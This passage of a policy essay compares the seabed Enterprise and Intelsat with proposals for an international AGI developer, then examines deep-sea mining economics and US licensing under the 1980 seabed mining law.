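Members invested in the system, paid to use it, and received a return on their money. They also had free access to its inventions and technical data. Comsat managed the organization and bought the satellites from outside companies through competitive contracts. Firms from a member country could receive work in proportion to that country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

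Votes were allocated by expected use. The United States had 60.1 per cent at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the Americans needed some European support. If members had not agreed within 60 days, the extra share required for decisions on matters such as budgets and launches fell to 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

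The first satellite went up in 1965, and the system covered every inhabited continent in time for the broadcast of the moon landing in 1969. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat, and created a procedure for allowing separate systems, which the interim agreements had ruled out. The United States had expected to lose influence under the permanent agreements and had accepted this in return for a quick start on favourable terms.

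Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. Intelsat faced more serious competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatized it in 2001.

The satellite operator Intelsat is an important counterexample to the Enterprise. Governments owned an international operator of a commercially valuable technology, kept competing systems out for a time, and achieved their goals. But the United States, which had the best technology, supported Intelsat from the beginning and wrote most of its rules, while the Enterprise had to rely on states that had not wanted it. The United States also needed other countries' consent to build a global satellite network, because the network required ground stations and radio frequencies in those countries.

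### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill drew on this history to propose a plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. He calls the plan a work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong, and only tentatively favours an international project. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

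The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the production of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, and very large companies could buy in later. MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make Chinese membership more likely.

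The project would divide its equity, or ownership shares, as follows:

- The United States would hold 52 per cent.
- The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them.
- Countries "in good standing" would receive 10 per cent, half of it in equal amounts and half according to population.
- Other investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

A country would be in good standing if it had not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. If 100 countries qualified, a country with 1 per cent of their combined population would receive 0.1 per cent of the equity, or $1 billion from a total profit of $1 trillion. It could also buy limited access to the project's models and trade in AI products. Countries that broke the rules would lose all of this.

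Members would agree to stop training frontier models, the most advanced kind, outside the project, though the draft treaty would let a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and could verify that the model would not meaningfully automate AI research. This threshold is a thousand times higher than the one in the consortium paper. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, and own the resulting models.

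Only countries would vote, in proportion to their equity. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

The plan allows companies to own equity without votes, and these rules don't make clear whether the two-thirds applies to all equity or only to voting equity. If it applied to all equity, the United States and the other founders would have just enough together, with 67 per cent. If it applied only to voting equity and companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only the other 77 per cent would count. The American share of the vote would then be 67.5 per cent, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The need for six founders would still restrain the United States, but the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's plan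 omits this condition.

MacAskill adds physical safeguards because he worries that the United States might take over the project once it had AGI. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of an encrypted copy of the model, and six founders would have to cooperate to unlock it. The Enterprise needed nothing comparable because seizing a nodule mine would have given a state some metal, rather than the decisive advantage over all other states that it might gain by seizing the first AGI.

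The arrangement would be temporary. Governments would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This follows Intelsat, but the analogy is weaker for AGI. In the 1960s the American lead in satellites was widely expected to shrink, so its partners could count on a stronger position in the next negotiation. The country that controlled the first AGI might instead be much more powerful five years later.

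### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that governments need to create a new operator. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests that ordinary companies should develop AGI under their home country's laws, while investors worldwide buy their shares. He describes this as close to the current situation, since anyone with enough money can already buy shares in some leading developers and their suppliers.

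His plan would allow either several companies or a single one. In the single-company version, the host government, probably the United States, could help one firm absorb its competitors or could refuse to license any others. That would create a monopoly without an international operator, which hardly came up in the seabed negotiations. The government could also regulate the company or stop it from releasing a dangerous product.

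Foreign investors would need some assurance that the host country would not seize the company. Bostrom suggests legal commitments, data centres in several countries, and remote switches that a group of foreign governments could use together. He also expects rich and powerful shareholders to defend the company to protect their investment. Private investors would provide most of the funds, so governments would not have to find hundreds of billions of dollars or wait for a treaty.

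Control would depend on the class of share. In an example in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one class carries one vote per share, another carries 10, and a third, for founders and other key parties, carries 1,000. If founders held 1 per cent of all shares, all in the third class, and the public held the rest in the first, the founders would have about 91 per cent of the votes. A reader commenting on the paper's LessWrong edition objected that the plan seems to legitimize extra influence for founders and early investors over a technology that affects everyone.

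Bostrom replies to such criticism by comparing his plan with realistic alternatives. An American government project would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's population from ownership. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts global share ownership at around 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. The comparison is fair for ownership, but it does not cover votes, and it does not show that share ownership would be more equal than a project that reserved a free stake for poor countries.

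### The terms side by side

The following table compares the Enterprise's main terms with those of the three AI proposals. "Unspecified" means a proposal does not settle the matter.

| Term | The Enterprise | Hausenloy and colleagues | Forethought | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | None; states and companies may also mine | Sole developer above a computing limit | Members stop frontier training elsewhere, unless the project approves it | Optional; one company or several |
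| Who pays | 1982: members, through loans and guarantees. 1994: no duty on members | Members; amounts unspecified | Members and other investors; total unspecified | Mainly private investors |
| Who supplies technology | 1982: contractors, by compulsory sale if necessary. 1994: open market or partners | Its own researchers; any transfer from companies unspecified | Companies under contract | The company itself |
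| Votes | 1982: no extra votes for funders. 1994: vetoes for groups of states in the Council | Unspecified | By equity, with 52 per cent for the United States; extra conditions for major decisions | By shares, with more votes for some classes |
| Existing companies | May mine under contract and compete | Must stop their largest training runs; compensation unspecified | May win contracts or buy equity without votes; compensation for the others unspecified | Continue, or merge in the single-company version |
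| Outsiders' share | The Authority must share the benefits of mining for mankind as a whole | None stated for countries that do not sign | 10 per cent of equity for countries in good standing | No guaranteed share; anyone allowed to invest may buy one |
| Review date | 1982: fifteen years after mining begins. 1994: no fixed date | Unspecified | Five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner | Unspecified |

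The biggest difference between the Enterprise and the Intelsat plan is how votes relate to funding. In 1982 the United States objected to paying a quarter of the costs for one vote out of 36, whereas under the Intelsat plan it would pay more than half of the costs and have more than half of the votes. This would resolve the objection, but only by giving other countries much less power than the Convention gave them. MacAskill accepts that his founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries any real say.

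The Intelsat plan has the same weakness as the 1982 treaty, because it fixes each country's share of the bill but not the total. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the countries in good standing received their 10 per cent free and everyone else paid the same price per share, the United States would owe about $578 billion for that run and the other eight founders about $167 billion between them. In 1982 the Heritage Foundation objected to an American commitment of $300 million for the first mine. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because investors in the Intelsat plan would expect profits, while the Enterprise's lenders were to receive no interest. Even so, few parliaments would approve such a sum without knowing much more about the returns.

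The plans also differ in what they offer countries with nothing to invest. The International Seabed Authority's *A collective vision of a shared future* explains that Article 140 of the Convention requires mining to benefit mankind as a whole, with particular regard to developing states. Under the article, a country's share does not depend on how much it has paid. The 10 per cent in the Intelsat plan comes closest to this principle, though a country would lose its share if other countries decided it had broken the rules.

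Existing companies are the hardest group to accommodate. The Convention did not require any mining company to close, and it gave pioneer investors priority for sites. Both the consortium and the Intelsat plan would stop most AI companies from continuing their most valuable work. Contracts would compensate the firms that won them, but under the Intelsat plan that might be only one firm. Bostrom doubts that even the winners would be satisfied, since an AI company could find contract work less attractive than running its own project.

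Some of the blanks in the table may not matter in a first sketch, and negotiators could fill them later, but the seabed case suggests that this can take decades. In *Treatment of the Enterprise in the Draft ISA Exploitation Regulations* (2026), the United Kingdom and the Interim Director-General of the Enterprise were still analysing how the mining rules should deal with the Enterprise, more than 43 years after governments signed the Convention. The Interim Director-General had earlier offered the Council two definitions of "contractor" to choose from. The delay did little harm while nobody was mining, but AI companies would keep training models while negotiators filled in the blanks.

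### Three readings of the precedent

On the most pessimistic reading, the Enterprise is a warning against international operators in general, and especially against one that would replace national companies. Writers in other fields have drawn even broader lessons. *A pragmatic approach to sovereignty on Mars* (2015) considers the American objections to the seabed rules and to a similar treaty on the Moon, and assumes that a successful regime for Mars "cannot require equitable sharing".

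That conclusion goes too far, because the 1994 Agreement kept the duty to share the benefits of mining, and most industrialized states then joined. Intelsat also counts against the pessimistic reading, because it shows that a leading state will sometimes create an international operator and make it work. A weaker version of the reading, limited to operators that the leading states did not design, could still be true. The consortium might be such an operator, depending on who wrote its treaty, but the operator in the Intelsat plan would not be.

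A narrower reading is that states should not force funders to support a competitor. If the terms that the 1994 Agreement removed or changed were the real obstacle, an AI body with better terms could avoid the Enterprise's fate. The Intelsat plan does fairly well on this test because it pays companies for their technology and gives the largest funder the most votes. The consortium cannot be judged on it until someone decides who pays and who votes.

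But mining companies in 1982 feared only a subsidized rival, whereas a monopoly would bar an AI company outside the project from competing at all. Its government would be paying to replace its own industry, and might object even if it controlled more than half of the votes. The narrower reading is therefore useful for deciding how to arrange funding and votes, but we can't learn from the Enterprise whether good terms could persuade a state to close down a successful industry.

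The Enterprise may also be a poor analogy. It was meant to earn money and share control of an industry, while an exclusive AI developer would be meant mainly to prevent a catastrophe. A country that mined nodules on its own would have taken some metal from the common heritage, but it would not have endangered everyone else. The political stakes also differ. Nobody expected the Enterprise's Governing Board to become a world government, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project could become one in practice, because its board would by default control systems far more capable than any person.

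It is unclear whether these differences make an international AI developer more or less likely. Fear of a catastrophe, or of being shut out by whoever builds AGI first, could bring in states that would not have joined for a share of seabed nickel. But the high stakes would also make a powerful state reluctant to let other countries control the project. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that military uses would make sharing harder, but note that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, because the Netherlands and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry.

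Even on this reading, the seabed talks are a useful record of how governments bargain over money, votes and technology. Their outcome is a less certain guide to AI, because companies already sell AI, while nobody has yet mined nodules commercially.

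## Did the treaty's terms or the metals market stop the Enterprise?

The Enterprise was never able to use the privileges that governments had argued over since 1976. When the Convention entered into force in November 1994, its members were already applying the new Agreement, so the Enterprise began its legal existence without guaranteed loans, a reserved share of nickel production or a claim on contractors' technology.

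One explanation is that the treaty's terms were at fault both times, first because the 1982 privileges kept out the states that had money and machines, and then because removing those privileges left an operator that could not pay for a mine. Another is that the terms hardly mattered, because anyone who mined nodules would have lost money. No contractor has mined the Area commercially either, even though contractors never depended on the Enterprise's loans, which supports the second explanation. Even Reagan acknowledged in 1982 that markets did not yet justify commercial mining.

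### Forecasts, prices and costs

American consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since Mero published his forecast in 1965. In today's money, he predicted that a ton of nodules would cost about $285 to mine, ship and process, and would yield metal worth $400 to $1,000.

The revenue forecast looks reasonable at recent prices. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026), copper averaged $13,012 a tonne in January 2026, and nickel was close to $18,000. A typical tonne of nodules from the Clarion-Clipperton Zone holds about 13 kilograms of nickel and 11 of copper. At those prices, the two metals in a tonne of nodules would be worth about $375 if a plant recovered all of them. Cobalt and manganese would probably bring the total within Mero's range.

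But these prices are unusually high. Copper had cost $8,916 a year earlier, and forecasters had expected only about $8,000 for 2026. A company has to commit money years before it sells any metal, so one good year is a weak reason to build a mine.

Mero's cost estimates were probably too low. Conrad Welling, of one of the mining consortia, thought the industry would need $1.5 billion to start. Repaying that over 20 years at 10 per cent interest would have taken about $176 million a year, or $59 a ton for a mine that raised three million tons annually. Mero's figure for all costs, including ships, crews and processing, was equivalent to only about $87 a ton in 1982 dollars. Nobody has yet run a commercial nodule mine, so even current cost figures are estimates.

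Demand for the metals eventually grew, but mines on land met it. The Authority now cites a forecast of about 3.75 million tonnes of nickel use in 2026. Samoa News' *Cook Islands Seabed Authority maintains exploration of deep-sea minerals continues* reports that Indonesia supplies around two-thirds of the world's mined nickel and that the Democratic Republic of Congo, formerly Zaire, produces 74 per cent of the cobalt. A government worried about depending on a few suppliers still has a reason to want nodules, much as Murphy did in 1979, but that does not lower the cost of mining them.

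A new producer could also easily oversupply the market. The International Seabed Authority cites a forecast that nickel will move from a surplus of 283,000 tonnes in 2025 to a deficit of 32,000 tonnes in 2026. The surplus equals the annual output of six seabed mines of the largest size the 1982 treaty allowed, and one such mine would more than cover the deficit.

But a poor market might not have stopped the Enterprise as the 1982 treaty designed it. The Heritage Foundation had put the cost of the first mine at $1.2 billion in 1979 dollars. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, borrowing half of this interest-free would have saved the Enterprise $60 million a year at first. Its temporary exemption from the payments that contractors owed might have saved another $16 million to $32 million a year, based on estimates the foundation cited. If the Enterprise produced the 38,000 tonnes of nickel a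 year that the treaty reserved for it, these savings would have been $2,000 to $2,400 a tonne, when nickel sold for around $6,000 a tonne.

A fully funded Enterprise might therefore have opened a mine that no private company would have considered. It might have survived on its privileges or lost its members' money. The metals market can explain why nobody mined at a profit, but governments sometimes run businesses at a loss, so the market does not fully explain why the Enterprise never mined. The Enterprise also lacked the money, because the states that would have lent it the most had rejected the treaty's terms.

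### Two offers and a staff of two

After 1994 the Enterprise existed only as a list of duties for the Secretariat. It received its first serious offer in 2012, when Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company that planned to mine metal sulphides in the waters of Papua New Guinea, proposed negotiating a joint venture to develop reserved areas in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The Council considered the proposal in 2013, thought it too early for the Enterprise to operate independently, and instead asked for a study of the legal, technical and financial implications.

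The Council's caution was a political choice, and because of it the Enterprise lost its first potential partner, Nautilus. But Nautilus collapsed in 2019 without opening its mine in Papua New Guinea, a project in which the Enterprise had no role. A joint venture between the two would probably have failed too.

In 2018, Poland's government, which already had an exploration contract, expressed interest in a joint venture with the Enterprise. The Council discussed the proposal but again left the Enterprise inside the Secretariat. The Secretary-General appointed Eden Charles, a lawyer and former diplomat from Trinidad and Tobago, as a special representative for the Enterprise. Without a separate negotiator, the Secretariat would have been bargaining for the Enterprise with a contractor it also helped to supervise. The talks did not lead to a formal application.

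In 2023 the Council created a separate post of interim Director General, which Charles now holds. His job includes the eight tasks of gathering and assessing information listed in the 1994 Agreement. The Council also wants him to represent the Enterprise's interests in negotiations on the mining rules, and to draft the rules the Enterprise would need to administer itself after independence.

Charles has a staff of one research assistant, while the Secretariat had 57 established posts in March 2026, according to the International Seabed Authority (2026). In his May 2026 report, he calls the Enterprise "lean" and says it relies on the Secretariat for some administration.

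Charles has nevertheless been looking for partners. In September 2025 he presented a draft joint-venture agreement to contractors at a meeting in Goa, India. The draft was for discussion only, since the Council would have to approve a formal text. A partner would provide the capital and technology and train the Enterprise's staff, while the Enterprise would contribute reserved areas. At a conference in Florida that November, he met a private contractor that the Authority has not named, and they were still discussing an agreement in May 2026. He also reported "very encouraging" talks, possibly with the same company, about ventures that would include transporting, processing and selling the metals.

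A formal application would oblige the Council to consider the Enterprise's independence, and its members are not ready. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, describes the July 2026 debate in *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026). Russia and India pointed out that nobody had defined the "sound commercial principles" that a joint venture must meet. France thought some steps towards making the Enterprise operational were premature. The African states wanted a clear road map for its development, and Ghana and Nigeria asked donors for money and technical help.

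### How companies reached the reserved areas without the Enterprise

Private money reached the reserved areas through developing states. These states and the companies they sponsor may apply for a reserved area if the Enterprise does not want it. A foreign mining company can therefore set up a subsidiary in a developing country, obtain that country's sponsorship and apply through the subsidiary. The parent company supplies the money and equipment, and the state receives payments from the company.

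Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining obtained reserved areas in this way. They received their exploration contracts in 2011 and 2012, and both are now subsidiaries of The Metals Company (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case*, 2026). Nautilus owned Tonga Offshore Mining when it approached the Enterprise, so it already knew how to get a reserved area without a joint venture.

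For a company, a sponsoring state is an easier partner than the Enterprise. The company can keep full ownership of the project, and it does not have to wait for the Council to make the Enterprise independent. It also avoids the risk that the contractor that gave up the area will use its right to partner with the Enterprise there.

The Enterprise can still claim a reserved area before a developing state gets it, but it has no money to work one. The company Impossible Metals Bahrain applied for reserved areas in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, and a letter dated 8 September 2025 informed the Secretary-General. Charles replied the next day that the Enterprise had no objection. The Legal and Technical Commission was still considering the application in May 2026.

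Delegates disagree about how closely a company must be tied to its sponsoring state. The test is "effective control", which the Convention does not define. Some delegates have taken this to mean economic control. Under that reading, a foreign-owned subsidiary might also need sponsorship from its parent company's home state and could find it harder to use the reserved areas. Others have taken it to mean regulatory control, which a state can exercise over a company registered under its laws. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports some progress in July 2026, after delegates began to ask who controls a company in practice, but they have not agreed on a definition.

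The best evidence that the 1994 terms hurt the Enterprise is that companies interested in the same seabed, under the same Authority and at the same metal prices, chose to work with states rather than the Enterprise. But those companies have not mined there commercially either. More attractive terms would probably have brought the Enterprise some exploration partners, but they are much less likely to have led to a mine.

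Access to a site did not guarantee progress for other public bodies. In 2025 the Commission identified three contractors whose performance needed continued attention. Two were state bodies, Kiribati's Marawa and the Cook Islands Investment Corporation, and the third was a private British company.

### The unfinished Mining Code

Contractors attribute the delay to the unfinished exploitation rules in the Authority's Mining Code. The Authority adopted exploration rules for nodules in 2000 and later added rules for two other kinds of deposit. In March 2026, 19 exploration contracts for nodules were in force. But a company that wanted to begin commercial mining would not yet know exactly what it had to pay or which environmental limits it had to meet.

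Delegates did not finish the rules at the July 2026 session. They still disagreed about subjects including environmental limits, payments, the rights of coastal states, the prevention of monopolies and the liability of parent companies. The Council asked the Secretariat to circulate a draft road map by 31 October, with written comments due by the end of the year. It also asked the Secretariat to publish a new negotiating text at least six weeks before the next meeting, which is due on 8–19 March 2027. Another meeting will follow in July, but the Council set no date for adopting the rules.

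By the end of the July session, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause on deep-sea mining, mainly because scientists know little about the damage it might do. Nauru complained that five years had passed since it invoked the two-year deadline for finishing the rules.

Many contractors are spending much less on exploration than they had planned, and they blame the missing rules. Some of the Enterprise's potential partners have also told Charles that the legal uncertainty is an obstacle. This explanation is plausible, since few banks would finance a mine without knowing its royalty rate. But a company that doubted it could make a profit would also have good reason to give it. Such a company could keep the option to mine later fairly cheaply by extending its exploration contract, and the Council approved nine such extensions in 2026.

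Since the deadline that Nauru invoked passed in 2023, a contractor could have applied to mine before the rules were finished, and the Council would have had to consider the application. None had applied by July 2026. This suggests that the lack of finished rules is not the only obstacle, though a company might also avoid applying to a Council that was likely to refuse.

### Mining where the Enterprise has no role

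The following table compares the Area with places where companies can look for nodules without the Enterprise, as of late 2026.

| Place | Role of the Enterprise | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' own sites in the Area | None | Exploration |
| Reserved areas | First refusal, but it has never taken a site | Exploration by developing states and companies they sponsor |
| Cook Islands waters | None | Exploration; no commercial harvesting authorized |
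| American waters off American Samoa | None | First leases awarded provisionally |
| The Area, under American law | None | No permit for commercial mining |

The Cook Islands have the largest nodule deposits under any one country's control, and their government can set its own terms. Researchers at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicted that commercial mining there could begin as early as 2027. But the country's regulator told Samoa News that exploration would continue until 2032.

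The United States auctioned two areas off American Samoa on 19 November 2026. Amanda Van Dyke (2026) reports in her industry newsletter article, *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry*, that two companies attended but only one bid. That company offered the minimum price of $3 million for each area, or about $47 a square kilometre, and will pay a 2 per cent royalty for the first five years of production. Investors were clearly not competing for the chance to mine. The low price may be partly because the nodules sampled there have, according to Van Dyke, lower concentrations of nickel, copper and cobalt than those in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone.

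American law has also offered companies a way to mine the Area without the Authority since 1980. Van Dyke reports in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* that no company had received a permit for commercial mining by November 2026, when an official of NOAA, the American ocean agency, promised the first within 12 months. The lack of permits is only limited evidence that the metals market held companies back, because most states reject the American claim that companies may mine there without the Authority's approval. Investors may have worried about their legal rights as well as their profits.

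These comparisons are all imperfect, but removing the Enterprise has not yet led to a commercial nodule mine anywhere. The metals market, including the cost of machinery that nobody has tested at full scale, therefore better explains the lack of mining so far. The treaty's terms better explain why the Enterprise has no money and no partner, and they would matter much more if mining became profitable.

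A profitable mine would provide the evidence needed to tell whether the treaty's terms or the metals market stopped the Enterprise. Suppose a contractor mined nodules in the Area for several years and its audited accounts showed a good return. Approving its mining contract would already have required the Council to consider making the Enterprise independent. If the Council still refused to do so, or if the Enterprise still could not find a partner, the market could no longer explain the Enterprise's absence. If a partner came forward soon after the first profits, the market would seem to have been the main obstacle.

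A mine that lost money in the Cook Islands or under an American permit would also support the market explanation, because the Authority's fees and rules would not have applied to it. Results from mines today would still leave some doubt about the 1980s, since a mine that is profitable at 2026 copper prices might well have gone bankrupt at 1985 prices.

### An industry that already has customers

If the metals market stopped the Enterprise, its failure is weak evidence against an exclusive international AI developer, because the AI industry has plenty of customers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). It earned $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to its stock market filing, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching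 $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of about $10 billion in the same quarter. The figure comes from an unnamed source cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the two companies have calculated revenue differently.

An international developer that took over these customers would have income from its first day, whereas the Enterprise would have had to borrow for years before it sold any metal. But the developer might not have profits to share. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A monopoly could save money by training one set of models instead of several competing ones, and it could charge more. However, if its main purpose was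 safety, it might have to delay or withhold its most profitable products.

Governments also cannot assume that revenue will keep rising at the same rate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue, a projection from current subscriptions and use, was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

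The existing AI companies would lose far more than the mining consortia did. In 1982 an investor could qualify as a pioneer by spending $30 million, and none of the pioneers had a working mine to close. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its November 2026 share offering price, and OpenAI's latest investors valued it at $1.25 trillion. If half of that value depended on future frontier models, a ban on training them could cost shareholders nearly $1.2 trillion. That is more than 200 times the expected cost of the Enterprise's first mine, adjusted for inflation since 1979. Amazon and Google would share the loss, since each holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion.

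Governments would also have to deal with the companies' contracts. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, and OpenAI to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Anthropic says many parts of its agreements cannot be cancelled or require payment even if it doesn't use the capacity. The new operator could take over these contracts, which would give it the computers it needed, but it would have to pay for them. If it did not take them over, the companies would still owe the money after losing the business that was supposed to provide it, and their suppliers would have good reason to join them in opposing the treaty.

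## What happens when a capable state stays outside

The United States has never accepted that the Authority's exclusive control of the Area applies to American companies, and since 1980 it has had its own law for licensing them to mine there. Nobody mined under that law, so for more than forty years the disagreement had few practical consequences. In 2025 the American government decided to use the law, so the Authority now has to deal with a capable state that intends to act alone.

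### A law that needed allies

President Carter signed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in June 1980, while his diplomats were still negotiating the Convention. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes it as an interim framework during the talks. The Act lets NOAA give American citizens and companies licences to explore and permits to mine commercially, although Congress allowed no commercial mining before 1988. The United States claimed no sovereignty over the seabed. It argued that mining, like fishing, was a freedom of the high seas, and that each government could regulate its own citizens when they mined there.

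This theory limited the protection a licence could give. The Act made a licence exclusive against other Americans and against companies from "reciprocating states", countries with similar laws that had agreed to respect American licences. The licence gave no protection against anyone else, because a country that claims only a freedom cannot forbid other countries from using the same freedom.

Congress also taxed the nodules to build a fund that the United States could share with other countries under a future treaty. The tax expired in June 1990, while the provisions on access to the minerals had no end date, according to *The Ore Without a Common Court* (Perera, 2026), an article in an independent newsletter.

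The United States needed partners to make its licences worth more. West Germany passed a similar law in 1980, Britain and France in 1981, Japan in 1982 and Italy in 1985. In August 1984 these five countries, Belgium, the Netherlands and the United States concluded the Provisional Understanding Regarding Deep Seabed Matters. Broadly, each promised not to license a site that another had already licensed or was considering. France, Japan and the Netherlands had by then signed the Convention, so they were keeping the option of mining under either system. The Preparatory Commission responded in 1985 by declaring that it would not recognize claims made outside the Convention.

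The eight states included most of the countries whose companies could mine the seabed, so for a time an American licence offered fairly good protection against likely rivals. After the 1994 Agreement, the other seven joined the Convention and accepted that their companies needed the Authority's approval. The United States kept its law but lost the partners that had made its licences valuable.

The behaviour of Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, suggests that this mattered to investors. Lockheed came to hold two of the four American exploration licences that NOAA issued in 1984, but it never mined under either. Instead, its British subsidiary obtained exploration contracts for other sites from the Authority in 2013 and 2016, with Britain as the sponsoring state.

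American governments also had a reason to hold back, because presidents of both parties asked the Senate to approve the Convention and would have gained little from undermining a system they hoped to join. But nodule mining was unprofitable throughout this period, so the rules were easy to respect.

### The 2025 order and the applications

On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up NOAA's reviews of mining in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced shortly afterwards that its American subsidiary, TMC USA, would apply to mine under the 1980 Act.

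NOAA then changed its rules, and since January 2026 a company has been able to apply for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit together. The Legal 500 reports that TMC USA submitted a combined application the day after the change and enlarged its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. NOAA received an amended version in March. The company has a separate application to explore a second area, which does not include a request to mine it.

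The American procedure has several stages, which news reports have sometimes confused. NOAA first checks that an application contains the required information. It then decides whether to "certify" the application, which requires evidence that the company has the money, equipment and expertise for the work. After certification, NOAA prepares an environmental impact statement and invites public comments before deciding whether to issue the licence or permit. The table shows how far the two applications had got by late November 2026.

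| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Exploration and commercial mining | Exploration |
| Size | About 65,000 square kilometres for mining | About 122,000 square kilometres |
| Information complete | 28 April 2026 | Yes |
| Certified | Decision expected by mid-December | May 2026 |
| Licence or permit issued | No | No |

WorkBoat, a trade magazine, notes that the April finding on Area A was not an approval. The dates for Area B come from Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). Its headline is wrong, because NOAA had certified the application but had not granted a licence. Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée* shows that the next decision on Area A is also about certification.

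The process has been fast by the Authority's standards but slower than TMC USA hoped. NOAA had expected to decide on certifying Area A by the end of October, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), a partisan article with a useful timetable. The company expected its permit by the first quarter of 2027, which now looks optimistic because the environmental review has not yet begun. In November an official promised a first permit within 12 months, which allows more time.

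American courts could also slow NOAA's licensing. The Act lets anyone with a valid legal interest sue NOAA for failing to carry out its duties. On 30 September two conservation groups challenged the certification of an exploration application, saying that NOAA had not released the company's environmental studies or the evidence that it was qualified (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). These groups want NOAA to follow American procedure, so a win would not establish that mining requires the Authority's permission.

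SeaX, American Metal Resources and American Deep Sea Minerals have since applied to explore the Clarion-Clipperton Zone under the Act. The Legal 500 mentions reports that nine companies in all are talking to the American government.

The applications made outside the Convention also affect the Enterprise directly. Its interim Director General told member states in May 2026 that these applications overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of the areas reserved for the Enterprise. According to the International Seabed Authority, he considers this a very serious concern because it could undermine the Enterprise's ability to take part in mining.

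He has good reason to worry, because a company has little to gain from sharing a site with the Enterprise if it can get the same site from NOAA. A site that someone else had mined would also be permanently worthless to the Enterprise, because nodules take millions of years to form (Mother Jones, *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre*, 2026).

### The Authority's inquiry

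The Authority has no power over NOAA or TMC USA, but it has contracts with two of The Metals Company's other subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining. Each contract covers about 75,000 square kilometres. Part of the seabed that TMC USA wants to mine lies inside these contract areas. The group first got access to this seabed through the sponsorship of Nauru and Tonga, and has now asked the United States for the right to mine some of it.

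In July 2025 the Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to look into contractors that might be breaking their obligations. All 21 contractors replied that they knew of no such problem, and NORI added that the Council's decision was unlawful. In March 2026 the Authority asked NORI whether it had contributed, or planned to contribute, to anyone taking resources from the Area outside the Convention, whether it had acted inconsistently with its exclusive rights under its contract, and whether it had passed exploration data to outsiders.

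The last question may matter most, because a mining application depends on survey data and much of what the group knows about these sites comes from work done under the Authority's contracts. But nobody has yet established that NORI broke any rule.

NORI asked the Commission to explain its procedure and the legal basis of the questions. The chair replied that the Commission was not in session and that she could not answer alone, but NORI's deadline of 31 May remained. On 5 June NORI brought a case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that deals with the Area. Tonga Offshore Mining brought a parallel case. These were the first disputes between opposing parties that the Chamber had heard.

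On 18 July the judges unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and give NORI enough information to answer the questions. They did not grant NORI's request to suspend the inquiry. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the most important point to be that the Chamber will review the fairness of the Authority's procedures even early in an investigation.

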